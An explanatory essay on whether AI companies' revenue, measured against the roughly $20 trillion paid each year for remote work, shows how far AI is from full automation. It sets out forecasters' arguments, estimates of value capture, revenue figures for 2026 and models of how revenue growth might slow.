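# AI revenue and measured economic impact as evidence of distance from full automation

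## What is the argument from AI's economic impact, and who makes it?

The economic-impact argument is a way of judging how far artificial intelligence is from doing all human work. Employers around the world pay tens of trillions of dollars a year in wages, and the companies that sell AI take in a small fraction of that. Some forecasters conclude that AI must still be a long way from doing what those workers do. A variant applies the same reasoning to national statistics on productivity and employment.

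The argument is part of a wider dispute over "timelines", or forecasts of when AI will match people in every area, a level many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The forecaster Ege Erdil gave the two ends of the range of estimates in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a century.

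Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI able to do most paid work would be worth trillions of dollars a year to employers.
2. Employers would soon pay for it.
3. They now pay far less than that.
4. So AI is not close to that ability.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the argument most bluntly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. If models were as capable as people, he wrote, buyers would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. He said the AI laboratories earned about four orders of magnitude too little, and he took that gap as a measure of how far the models fell short. His figure is too high, because Erdil had put the whole industry's revenue in the low tens of billions that spring, which makes the gap roughly three orders of magnitude, but the argument hardly depends on the difference. For premise 2, Patel relied on the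 claim that firms would find capable AI easier to take on than new staff.

Premises 1 and 2 together predict a very large flow of money if AI can fully automate work. That money is absent, so AI probably lacks this ability. The strength of the argument depends on how confident one can be in the prediction. People who stress adoption lag, the delay between a technology being able to do a job and firms using it widely for that job, deny premise 2. They think the ability could be here, or nearly here, even if the payments come years later.

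Other critics accept all four lines as a description of today, but they dispute that a large gap in revenue means full automation is far off. A forecaster needs that inference to name any date. If AI becomes useful late and suddenly, it could earn little until shortly before it can do nearly everything.

### The terms, using one bookkeeping firm

A hypothetical firm pays ten bookkeepers a total of $600,000 a year. Together they work 20,000 hours and prepare 10,000 tax returns. In March the firm subscribes to an AI service at $1,000 a month.

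The seller's *revenue* is what the firm has paid it. Its *run-rate revenue* is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so at the end of March the seller can report $12,000 from the firm after receiving only $1,000. If the firm cancels in May, the seller never receives most of the $12,000. AI companies usually report run-rate revenue because they are growing so fast that last year's total is out of date.

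The service's *value* is what it saves the firm. Suppose it saves the bookkeepers 4,000 hours a year, which had cost the firm $120,000 in wages. The seller collects $12,000 of that, so its *value capture* is 10%. The firm keeps the rest, or passes it on to its clients if competitors force it to cut its fees. AI revenue can therefore be small even when AI creates a lot of value.

*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. The firm used to produce 0.5 returns per hour. It now produces 10,000 returns in 16,000 hours, or 0.625 per hour, a rise of 25%. *Total factor productivity* compares output with labour and capital combined, so it excludes the part of the gain that came from extra equipment. Suppose labour and equipment together used to cost $800,000. The firm now spends $120,000 less on labour and $40,000 more on AI and new computers, so it produces the same number of returns for $720,000,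 and its total factor productivity has risen by about 11%.

Besides filling in forms, the bookkeepers call clients about missing receipts, notice when a figure looks odd and learn the new rules every spring. *Remote work automation* is the point at which AI can do all of that, along with every other job that a person can do from a computer at home. *Full automation* is the point at which machines can do every paid task at least as well and as cheaply as people, including cleaning the firm's office and repairing its wiring. Both terms describe what machines can do, so either point could be reached before the firm has dismissed anyone.

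People can easily underestimate how much a job involves. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel, Erdil gave the example of travel agents. They book flights and hotels, but booking takes up little of their working time, so a system that could book flights perfectly would leave most of the job undone.

This firm illustrates the economic-impact argument. An AI that could replace all ten bookkeepers would be worth up to $600,000 a year to their employer, who pays $12,000 for the current service. An outsider who knew only those two figures would guess that the service does a small part of the work. That guess could be wrong, because the owner may not have found the time to reorganise the office, or competition may have driven down the price of a service that can do the whole job. Next year's version may also go from doing a fifth of the job to doing all of it.

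### How much should low revenue count?

A likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the rival view is true. A ratio near one means the observation gives little reason to prefer either view.

Suppose that on a "near" view, remote work automation will arrive within three years, and on a "far" view, it will take more than fifteen. AI companies earn a small fraction of what remote workers earn. Someone might think this 90% likely on the far view and 30% likely on the near one (both figures are illustrative), which makes it three times as likely on the far view. A person who began at even odds should then favour the far view by three to one, a probability of 75%. A person who began at four to one for the near view should still favour it, but only by four to three.

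Now suppose that firms are slow to adopt AI. Low revenue would then be likely even shortly before automation, say with a probability of 80%. The ratio falls to about 1.1, and someone who started at even odds would move only to 53% that automation is far off. Both cases use the same revenue figure, so the disagreement is about how surprising that figure would be if automation were near.

Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's business partner, made a similar argument in the same interview. Patel asked whether he would change his mind if OpenAI reached $100 billion in revenue. Besiroglu said he would update his view only slightly, because he already gave that about a 40% chance, but that $500 billion would change it a lot. Erdil added that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, and nobody infers from this that oil is about to transform the economy.

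### Who holds what

Erdil chose revenue because he found no better trend to extrapolate. No benchmark measures whether AI can automate remote work, and impressions of how clever a system is are subjective. The forecast also depends heavily on which economic measure is used. Extrapolating the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would give a timeline of a century or longer. Erdil estimated that AI would earn about $20 trillion a year once it could do all remote work. He calculated that revenue would reach that level in about eight years if exponential growth continued unbroken, but he expected growth to slow before then.

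That gave him a median of about twenty years from April 2025, or roughly 2045, for remote work automation, meaning he thinks it is equally likely to happen before or after that date. He gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier. The two men had just founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so they are not sceptics about AI's future. They expect explosive growth once automation is broad, with the economy eventually doubling every year, because an automated economy can reinvest its output in more machines, chips and research.

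Even people who share most of their assumptions can disagree, or be unsure, about how much economic growth AI's abilities will produce and when. In a 2025 conversation, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, gave different estimates of when economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett also said that even if AI as good as humans at everything existed and ran cheaply, he would be only 70 to 80% sure of growth above 30% a year.

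Fast scenarios put events in a different order. In the best known, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and improves itself rapidly from there. The story ran somewhat ahead of its writers' own forecasts. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) notes that when they published it, they expected a superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than in the story, and that a later revision of their model added another one to two years. The scenario is driven by a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software, which yields better AI, without waiting for more chips or for wider use in the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on AI risk, that the companies' actual plan is to automate AI research first. A company that does this uses its own product internally, so it need not first make large sales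 to other businesses, such as bookkeeping firms.

Erdil doubts the software feedback loop. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and expects progress to stall if the supply of chips for experiments does not grow along with the supply of ideas. He conceded that these arguments were "not very strong". In November 2026, Patel (2026) brought him together with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, had a median of 2040 for full automation. He had earlier placed a milestone that was no more demanding in 2045. He gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in the feedback loop.

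Patel has revised his own view further. His December 2025 essay is still the clearest statement of the premises, but it no longer reflects his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, though until recently he said it was most of a decade away. AI's sudden success in mathematics persuaded him, because he thinks AI research offers the same kind of well-defined problems with checkable answers.

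In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything in the economy. He noted that it can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot edit his videos. He therefore keeps premise 4 but no longer expects a long wait. Patel hinted at this in his 2025 essay, where he observed that a few top performers create much of the value in office work. Models that fall short of them may earn little, while models that match them could have an explosive effect.

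Many economists expect AI to have a more ordinary effect. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast predicted that economists would consider a forecast of 10% annual growth by 2035 insanely high, while AI forecasters would consider it insanely low. (At 10% a year, an economy doubles in a little over seven years.) Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, holds a view close to the economists'. In his keynote lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that AI is best understood as a normal technology unless some break such as self-improvement intervenes, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, low revenue is consistent with a powerful technology spreading at the usual speed, and revenue would look much the same whether the laboratories were close to their goal or far from it.

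### The level and the growth rate

People who expect full automation to take a long time point to the current level of AI revenue, while those who expect it soon point to how fast that revenue is growing. A thousandfold gap, or about ten doublings, would close in ten years if revenue doubled every year, and in a little over three if it grew eightfold every year.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) calculated in July that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown at an eightfold annual rate over the previous six months. He said the two companies were on track for a revenue run-rate above $200 billion by the end of the year. Patel had predicted in December 2025 that models would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, still without having automated all knowledge work. Wiblin gave revenue as one reason for shortening his timeline by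 about a year, but warned against extrapolating from a few months of data.

Erdil has taken the growth rate seriously for longer than most. In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 written dialogue with Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he guessed that leading laboratories might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years. By early 2025 he expected them to reach that range in 2028 or 2029. He told Barnett that this error was probably the most informative evidence he had received, more informative than any result in mathematics, and he cut his median estimate for the time until remote work is automated from forty years to thirty.

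Growth in AI revenue may be only modest evidence of how close full automation is. A 2026 forum post, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, used revenue and benchmark trends to argue that long timelines are no longer the cautious default. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same growth would also appear in an investment bubble, or if AI were useful in only a few narrow applications. Programming is an obvious candidate, and a company can multiply its sales to programmers for some time before it saturates that market.

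## How much would AI earn if it could do all remote work?

To call AI revenue low, a forecaster needs a figure to compare it with. Erdil's $20 trillion a year is roughly what the world's employers pay for work that people could do from home. He reached it in five steps:

1. US workers receive about 60% of the country's output (GDP) as pay.
2. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages.
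3. Those jobs therefore pay about $7.4 trillion a year.
4. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so the worldwide figure would be four times as large, or about $30 trillion.
5. Most other countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowered the total to about $20 trillion.

The arithmetic is correct. 46% of 60% is 27.6%, and $7.4 trillion is 27.6% of a GDP of $26.8 trillion. Using the 2024 US GDP of about $29 trillion would give $8 trillion, but the difference is too small to matter here.

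The 46% is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), written early in the pandemic to find out how much work could continue under social distancing. Dingel and Neiman used surveys of workers in nearly 1,000 US occupations and ruled out any occupation with an obvious obstacle to remote work, such as spending most of the day on foot or hardly ever using email. That left 37% of jobs. These pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages if people in all occupations work the same hours.

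Dingel and Neiman called their 37% estimate an upper bound because they excluded only jobs with clear obstacles to working from home. They counted nearly all teachers as able to work from home, and reclassifying them would lower the figure by about six percentage points. A few results look plainly wrong: the method classified childcare workers and couriers as able to work from home, but not travel agents or telephone operators. Dingel and Neiman reversed all four when they sorted the occupations by hand as a check.

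A job that someone can do from home in an emergency may still include tasks that require physical presence. In Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett therefore had GPT-4o classify individual tasks. It labelled 34% of them as remote, but in only 13% of occupations were all five of the most important tasks remote. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) used a much broader category, "cognitive" occupations, which covers 62.4% of US workers, including nurses and shop assistants. They assumed that AI will eventually be able to do all of this work.

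Replacing the 46% with 13% gives a US wage bill of $2.1 trillion, and replacing it with 62.4% gives $10 trillion. Both figures are rough because a group's share of jobs can differ from its share of wages. Even so, the choice of which jobs to count can change the answer almost fivefold.

The cut from $30 trillion to $20 trillion matters less. Erdil gave no calculation for it, but it can be roughly checked because Dingel and Neiman also applied their method to 85 other countries. In countries with less than a third of US income per head, the share of jobs that can be done from home is perhaps half the US share. In Sweden and the United Kingdom it is above 40%, close to the US share. If every country outside the US had half the US share, the world total would be $18.5 trillion. If half of the output outside the US came from countries like Sweden and half from poorer ones, it would be about $24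 trillion. So $20 trillion is a reasonable estimate of what employers now pay for work that can be done from home.

### How much of the money would reach the sellers?

Employers would pay a different amount for AI than they now pay workers. Erdil used the wage bill as his revenue threshold, in effect assuming that AI companies would collect a dollar for every dollar of wages they replaced.

If only one company sold AI that could do all the work of a firm's ten bookkeepers, it could charge almost the full $600,000 a year they earn, because the firm would have no cheaper option. If a second company sold equally good AI, the two would undercut each other until the price came close to the cost of running the system. Their combined revenue would then be about 10% of the old wage bill if computing cost $60,000 a year, or half if it cost $300,000.

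Even a monopolist can't charge more than human workers would for the same work, and that limit can fall. Bookkeepers who lose their jobs may offer to work for less, and the AI company then has to match the lower wage. The $20 trillion total is calculated at today's wages, so it doesn't account for any such fall.

Competition among AI companies is already strong. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counts eight developers whose models offer the best available combinations of quality and price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and a developer typically holds such a position for only a few months. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that a standard index of market concentration, on which a monopoly scores 10,000, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. That is equivalent to going from about two equal-sized companies to about five.

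Prices have fallen accordingly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, the best available in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. For translation, users paid an average of $0.17 per million tokens of input (tokens are short pieces of text, and a million make about 750,000 English words). At an illustrative rate of ten cents a word, a human translator would charge $75,000 for the same amount. Even if the translated text costs several times as much as the input, AI companies collect a tiny fraction of one per cent of what the human would have charged. Human translators may do the job better, so the comparison is not exact, but it illustrates what can happen to revenue when many companies can automate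 the same task.

In the same data, however, the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they kept moving to better models as the older ones became cheap. Models that anyone can download and run cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet had only about a quarter of the usage in December 2025. Buyers will evidently pay extra for the newest capabilities or for a supplier they trust. It is unclear how long that would last once AI could do every remote job. A drug company might pay a great deal for an AI that is better at chemistry, but a firm has little use for better bookkeeping if its books are already correct.

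AI companies also have some choice over how much of AI's value they collect. They charge developers a flat price per token, with no subscription or bulk discount. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets this as a sign that they currently put adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. They may try to collect a larger share later, if competition allows.

William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that they kept about 7% when an innovation was new, then lost about a fifth of their extra profit each year as others caught up.

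His 2% is not directly a share of revenue, because he counted only profit above the normal return on investment. Revenue also has to cover chips, buildings and electricity. An AI company could keep 2% of the value as extra profit and still take in 50% of it as revenue, if computing and a normal return used up the other 48%. For revenue to be as low as 2% of the wage bill, AI would have to be almost free to run.

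Erdil expects AI that can do all remote work to be expensive, at least at first, because he thinks it will initially need at least as much computing as the brains of the people who do that work today. He also thinks AI's advantage over people shrinks as tasks get harder. By his estimate, computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at jobs such as researching and writing a report. He pictured the world spending $10 trillion a year on data centres in twenty years. Buyers would have to cover most of that, so on this view revenue would be around half of the wage bill. The thousandfold fall in the price of GPT-4's abilities suggests that a high cost might not last long.

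One critic of his essay guessed that AI companies would collect 10% of the value, which lowers the threshold to $2 trillion. The table applies four possible shares to the $20 trillion wage bill.

| Share of the wage bill that sellers collect | Revenue threshold, per year | What could produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $0.4 trillion | Many competing sellers, and AI that costs almost nothing to run |
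| 10% | $2 trillion | Many competing sellers, and AI that costs about a tenth as much as the workers |
| 50% | $10 trillion | AI that costs about half as much as the workers, or sellers with few competitors |
| 100% | $20 trillion | A monopoly, or AI that costs as much as the workers |

The highest threshold is 50 times the lowest. For comparison, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimated in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. The lowest threshold is less than four times that amount, and the highest is about 180 times.

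All these figures measure what final customers spend. A coding start-up pays an AI laboratory, which pays a cloud company, which buys chips from Nvidia, so adding up the revenue of all four would count the same money several times. Erdil compared his $20 trillion with Nvidia's sales. By his figures, buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, several times the AI industry's yearly revenue, because companies buy chips up front and hope to earn the money back later. His measure therefore started closer to the threshold than customers' spending did.

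### Would cheaper work mean more of it?

The table is based on employers buying as much remote work as they do now. They would probably buy more if it were cheap. The bookkeeping firm, for example, could check every client's accounts every night instead of once a year.

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which describes how readily buyers shift towards something when it becomes relatively cheaper. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, a task's share of all spending changes according to

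new share = old share × (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − σ),

where prices are relative to the general price level. They set σ at 0.5. If the price of a task falls to a tenth of its old level, its share of spending then falls to about 32% (the square root of a tenth), because buyers take roughly three times as much of it. In an economy of unchanged size, sellers charging a tenth of today's wages would earn $6.3 trillion instead of $2 trillion. Sellers charging a fiftieth would earn $2.8 trillion instead of $0.4 trillion, so the gap between the highest and lowest thresholds would shrink from a factor of 50 to about 7. If σ were exactly 1, revenue would be $20 trillion whatever the price, and above 1 it would rise as prices fell.

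Automating an industry can shrink or grow its share of the economy. As Epoch AI recounts, machines made farming far more productive, and farming's share of the US economy shrank to 1 or 2% because people can eat only so much. When powered looms made cloth cheap in Britain, textiles became a larger part of the economy because people found many uses for more cloth.

Barnett tried values of σ from 0.5 to 10 for remote and in-person work, and assumed that AI multiplied the supply of remote work by 100 to 1,000. US GDP doubled when σ was 0.5 and grew more than tenfold when it was 10. At 0.5, Epoch AI's equation implies that if there were a hundred times as much remote work, total payments for it would fall to about 4% of today's level, even as GDP nearly doubled. In-person work would be scarce, so buyers would take that much remote work only at less than a thousandth of its present price. 4% of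 Erdil's wage bill is about $0.8 trillion. At 10, payments would multiply many times over, and $20 trillion would be far too low a threshold.

Barnett preferred the high values of σ. He noted that about a third of US workers started working from home in 2020 and GDP fell by only about 9%, which suggests to him that remote work can replace much in-person work. But most of those people did their old jobs from home, so this is weak evidence for a value as high as 10 in an economy with a hundred times as much remote labour and about the same number of in-person workers. He also cited research on how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other, where most estimates of σ lie between 1 and 3.

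Direct evidence from AI sales is limited. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that run the same model at different prices, and found that a 1% price cut raised usage by slightly more than 1%, which leaves revenue almost unchanged. Some of that extra usage presumably came from customers switching from rival companies, so a price cut across the whole market would probably raise usage by less. But the estimate uses day-to-day price changes, and firms need much longer than a day to find new uses for cheap AI, so the long-run increase could be larger.

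### Is high revenue a necessary sign of automation, or a sufficient one?

Leaving aside changes in how much work employers buy, three numbers determine what AI would earn from replacing remote workers:

revenue = share of remote work that AI does × share of wages that sellers collect × $20 trillion.

Revenue of $2 trillion could mean either that AI does all remote work and sellers collect 10% of the wages, or that it does a fifth of remote work and sellers collect half of the wages for that work. A few highly paid professions done mostly at computers, such as programming, law and financial analysis, could supply a large part of that fifth. AI could replace the people who do these jobs and still be unable to run a project or teach a class.

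AI companies can also earn money without replacing anyone, by selling entertainment, companionship or advertising. Very high revenue is therefore not sufficient evidence that AI can do all remote work.

How much AI revenue reveals about AI's abilities depends on how fast it grows. Given ten or fifteen years, companies could build products for every industry around AI not much better than today's, and together these might earn trillions. Some forecasters accept this but argue that revenue of $10 trillion a year by 2029 would suggest more capable AI, because nobody could rebuild so many industries around a limited tool that quickly. This seems right, since AI that could take over a professional's existing job would require much less rebuilding and is therefore a more likely explanation for such rapid growth.

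AI might also be able to do all remote work without earning high revenue. If sellers collected only 2% of the wages for that work, they would earn $0.4 trillion. They might earn even less for a while if firms took years to adopt the technology or a laboratory kept its best system for its own research.

A low share, however, supports the "near" view less than it first appears to. If sellers collect 2% of the value of AI's work today, the $110 billion in Azhar's estimate corresponds to $5.5 trillion of work, more than a quarter of all the remote work in the world. At 10% it corresponds to 5.5% of remote work, and at 100% to about 0.5%. Anyone who attributes low revenue to a 2% share must therefore believe that AI already does work on a scale that employers and statisticians would find hard to miss, even allowing for value that GDP does not record. The share could instead be high now and fall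 later, as competitors catch up and computing gets cheaper. In that case AI does little of the world's remote work today, and its revenue could grow much more slowly than the amount of work it takes over.

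## How much does AI earn now, and where do the trends lead?

Customers worldwide are paying for generative AI at a rate of nearly $200 billion a year. That is about 1% of Erdil's $20 trillion threshold and 10% of the $2 trillion one. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gave the figure in August, citing Azeem Azhar's research firm, Exponential View, which had put the rate at $175 billion in June. Azhar's figure of $110 billion for the year to June is lower because it is the total spent over that year rather than the latest annual rate.

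Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, make most of the sales of leading AI models. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as these two, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic published its accounts this autumn before selling shares to the public, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September. OpenAI is still privately owned, but it told investors that it took in $10 billion in the same three months, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The chipmaker Nvidia earned more than four times as much as the two together. (Its quarters end almost four weeks later than theirs.)

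| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $11.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $6.7 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $96.2 billion | $57.0 billion |

Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%. Their combined revenue grew by about 75% and then by 48%, so growth slowed much less than Anthropic's results alone suggest. Some customers probably switched suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed Anthropic's weak quarter partly on unpopular models and a strong new rival from OpenAI, and mentioned claims that usage dips at that time of year.

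Lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52% at the same usage. The cuts may even have increased usage enough to make up for the lost revenue, since a 10% fall in price raises usage by 12 to 18%, according to *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary of Exponential View's research.

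Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again, and in October it did. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calculated that its run-rate revenue rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion that month. Anthropic calculates run-rate revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can inflate the figure a lot. Four times the third quarter's revenue is only $68 billion. Anthropic also warned investors that run-rate growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

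OpenAI ended September with a run-rate of about $50 billion, bringing the two companies' total to roughly $130 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. In July, Wiblin thought they were on track to pass $200 billion by the end of December. To do that, they would have to grow by half in two or three months. They grew slightly less than that in the whole third quarter, so they will probably fall a little short.

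### Counting each dollar once

Counting the same money more than once can nearly double total AI revenue. In an example from Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a programmer pays $100 for Cursor, a coding app. Cursor pays about $60 of that to Anthropic or OpenAI to use their models, and the model maker pays about $30 to a cloud company for computing. The three companies report $190 in revenue between them, although the customer spent only $100. Exponential View avoids this by crediting each company with what it keeps: $40 for the app, $30 for the model maker and $30 for the cloud company.

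Published totals for "the AI market" also cover very different things. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares several for 2025. The smallest, $37 billion, was what US businesses spent on generative AI. The largest, almost $1.5 trillion, was a forecast of all AI spending worldwide. Dubach's own conservative figure was $63 billion to $72 billion. Reaching $20 trillion would take nine doublings from the smallest total but fewer than four from the largest.

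Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are not quite comparable. When a business buys AI models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. If those companies kept a fifth of each sale (an illustrative share), Anthropic's $17 billion would be about $15.3 billion under OpenAI's method. Anthropic's method is still better for comparison with the revenue threshold, because the threshold measures what customers pay.

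Chip sales are a poorer guide to how useful AI is. Nvidia sells mainly to companies that build data centres. In the latest quarter, the largest cloud companies bought $60 billion of its $108 billion of data-centre products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These buyers pay up front, and many of the chips go to training new models, which brings in no money until someone pays to use the result. A surge in chip sales could therefore mean that AI has become more useful or only that investors have become more hopeful.

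In the first quarter of 2026, customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI, while roughly $100 billion went on chips. Writing about that quarter in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, the economist Brad DeLong said nobody really knows whether the buyers are paying for real productivity or for a chance at something much bigger. The gap has since narrowed, with Nvidia's data-centre sales now running at about $430 billion a year, a little over twice what customers pay for AI.

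### Three ways to extend the trend

Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue because the company reports every quarter and sells to almost everyone who builds AI, not just the labs. He used three methods to extend it from its early 2025 level to $20 trillion.

On the first curve, revenue keeps growing at a constant percentage rate and reaches the threshold in seven or eight years. On the second, it rises by a constant amount. Erdil noticed that Nvidia's annualized sales had done this since early 2023, increasing by about $20 billion every quarter. At that rate, $80 billion a year, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which he thought clearly too pessimistic. He found the third curve, which lies between these two, the most plausible. Revenue grows exponentially at first, but the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

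Erdil's precedent for a slowdown was the dot-com boom. The worldwide revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average between 1990 and 2000, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, and is still below $10 trillion today. Erdil counted ten doublings in the 1990s and at most two since, after adjusting for inflation. His $10 trillion limit would allow for nearly three, but growth slowed drastically either way.

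The comparison with the internet leaves some room for short timelines. Internet revenue was at $800 billion when its growth slowed, about four times what AI earns now, so AI revenue could follow the same path and still double twice more in quick succession. If it then grew at the average pace of internet companies since 2000, it would take around nine years to get from $800 billion to $2 trillion, and more than 25 years to get from $800 billion to $10 trillion.

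Fast-growing software companies tend to slow down much sooner. In the discussion under *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Josh You quoted data from the investment firm ICONIQ showing that once such companies earn more than $50 million a year, their growth rates drop by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. Erdil's assumption of 30% is mild by comparison.

So far, however, revenue growth at the leading AI companies has sped up. You and Bye calculated that the combined revenue run-rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a 7.5-fold annual rate in 2026 up to August. The companies did not expect this. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026, and Anthropic for fourfold at most. Anthropic's run-rate instead went from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months.

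### How much difference the slowdown makes

Suppose that revenue now doubles in T years, and that its growth rate is multiplied by some factor q at each doubling. The first doubling takes T years, the second takes T/q, the third T/q², and so on. Adding up N doublings gives

time = T × (q^−N − 1) ÷ (q^−1 − 1),

or simply N × T if q is 1. Constant growth means a q of 1, and Erdil's middle curve a q of 0.7. Linear growth means a q of 0.5, because each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before.

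An illustrative starting point is AI revenue of $150 billion a year, doubling every six months. Reaching $20 trillion would require a 133-fold increase, or about seven doublings. Seven doublings take 3.5 years at a constant growth rate, 13 years on the middle curve, and 64 years with linear growth.

The latest industry figure is nearly $200 billion. By mid-2026, revenue had been growing by about 35% a quarter for more than a year, according to *The State of the AI Economy*, doubling about every 0.58 years. The table applies the formula to both starting points.

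| Starting revenue and doubling time | Threshold | Doublings needed | q = 1 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $150 billion, 0.5 years | $20 trillion | 7 | 3.5 years | 13 years | 64 years |
| $150 billion, 0.5 years | $2 trillion | 3.7 | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 6.2 years |
| $200 billion, 0.58 years | $20 trillion | 6.6 | 3.9 years | 13 years | 57 years |
| $200 billion, 0.58 years | $2 trillion | 3.3 | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |

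The starting figure makes little difference. The slowdown matters a great deal for the higher threshold but much less for the lower one of $2 trillion, which AI would reach within about six years on every curve. If sellers would collect only a tenth of the wages they replace, these revenue trends don't support a long timeline unless growth slows even more abruptly than on the linear curve. The wait could still be long, because AI might earn $2 trillion without being able to do all remote work.

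Erdil wrongly claimed that any slowdown at all would lead to a timeline of several decades, and that the exact figure of 30% was therefore not essential. When he wrote, Nvidia's revenue needed about seven more doublings. If its growth rate had fallen by 10% at each doubling, his seven or eight years would have become ten or eleven. A timeline of twenty years would have required a fall of about 25% at each doubling.

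The current value of q is hard to determine. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the combined revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic slowed by an amount that corresponds to a q of about 0.6. For Anthropic alone, q would be about 0.4, while OpenAI's growth rose. Over the previous two years, q was above 1 for the two companies together. The whole industry's steady growth of 35% a quarter corresponds to a q of about 1, but if that growth lasted only slightly more than a year, it covers fewer than two doublings.

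There may also be no single q. You and Bye suggested that revenue could come in bursts, each started by a new AI ability. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT. By the end of 2023 it was earning at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, and growth then slowed to about threefold a year. They thought that coding agents, programs that carry out whole programming tasks on their own, might have started a second burst at the end of 2025. If so, growth should slow as programmers finish adopting them, then speed up again if AI learns to handle large projects or office work outside programming. A forecaster would then need to know how many bursts are still to come, and couldn't work that out from past revenue.

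Anthropic's customer base has widened, which is some evidence that it is not exhausting a small market. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. But its five largest customers still accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

### The same trend as a case for short timelines

One forecaster used revenue early in 2026 to argue for a very short timeline:

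1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may keep doing so.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. So AGI will arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

He used "AGI" to mean AI that contributes more to AI research than people do, so that losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people. This is a much lower bar than full automation. The upper limit in step 2 comes from the size of the world economy. If one company earned about a tenth of the world's output, the AI industry as a whole would probably earn most of it, and AI that could do that would surely be AGI. The lower limit is mostly a guess. Walmart's revenue is about $700 billion a year, so $100 billion is not in itself a sign of anything extraordinary.

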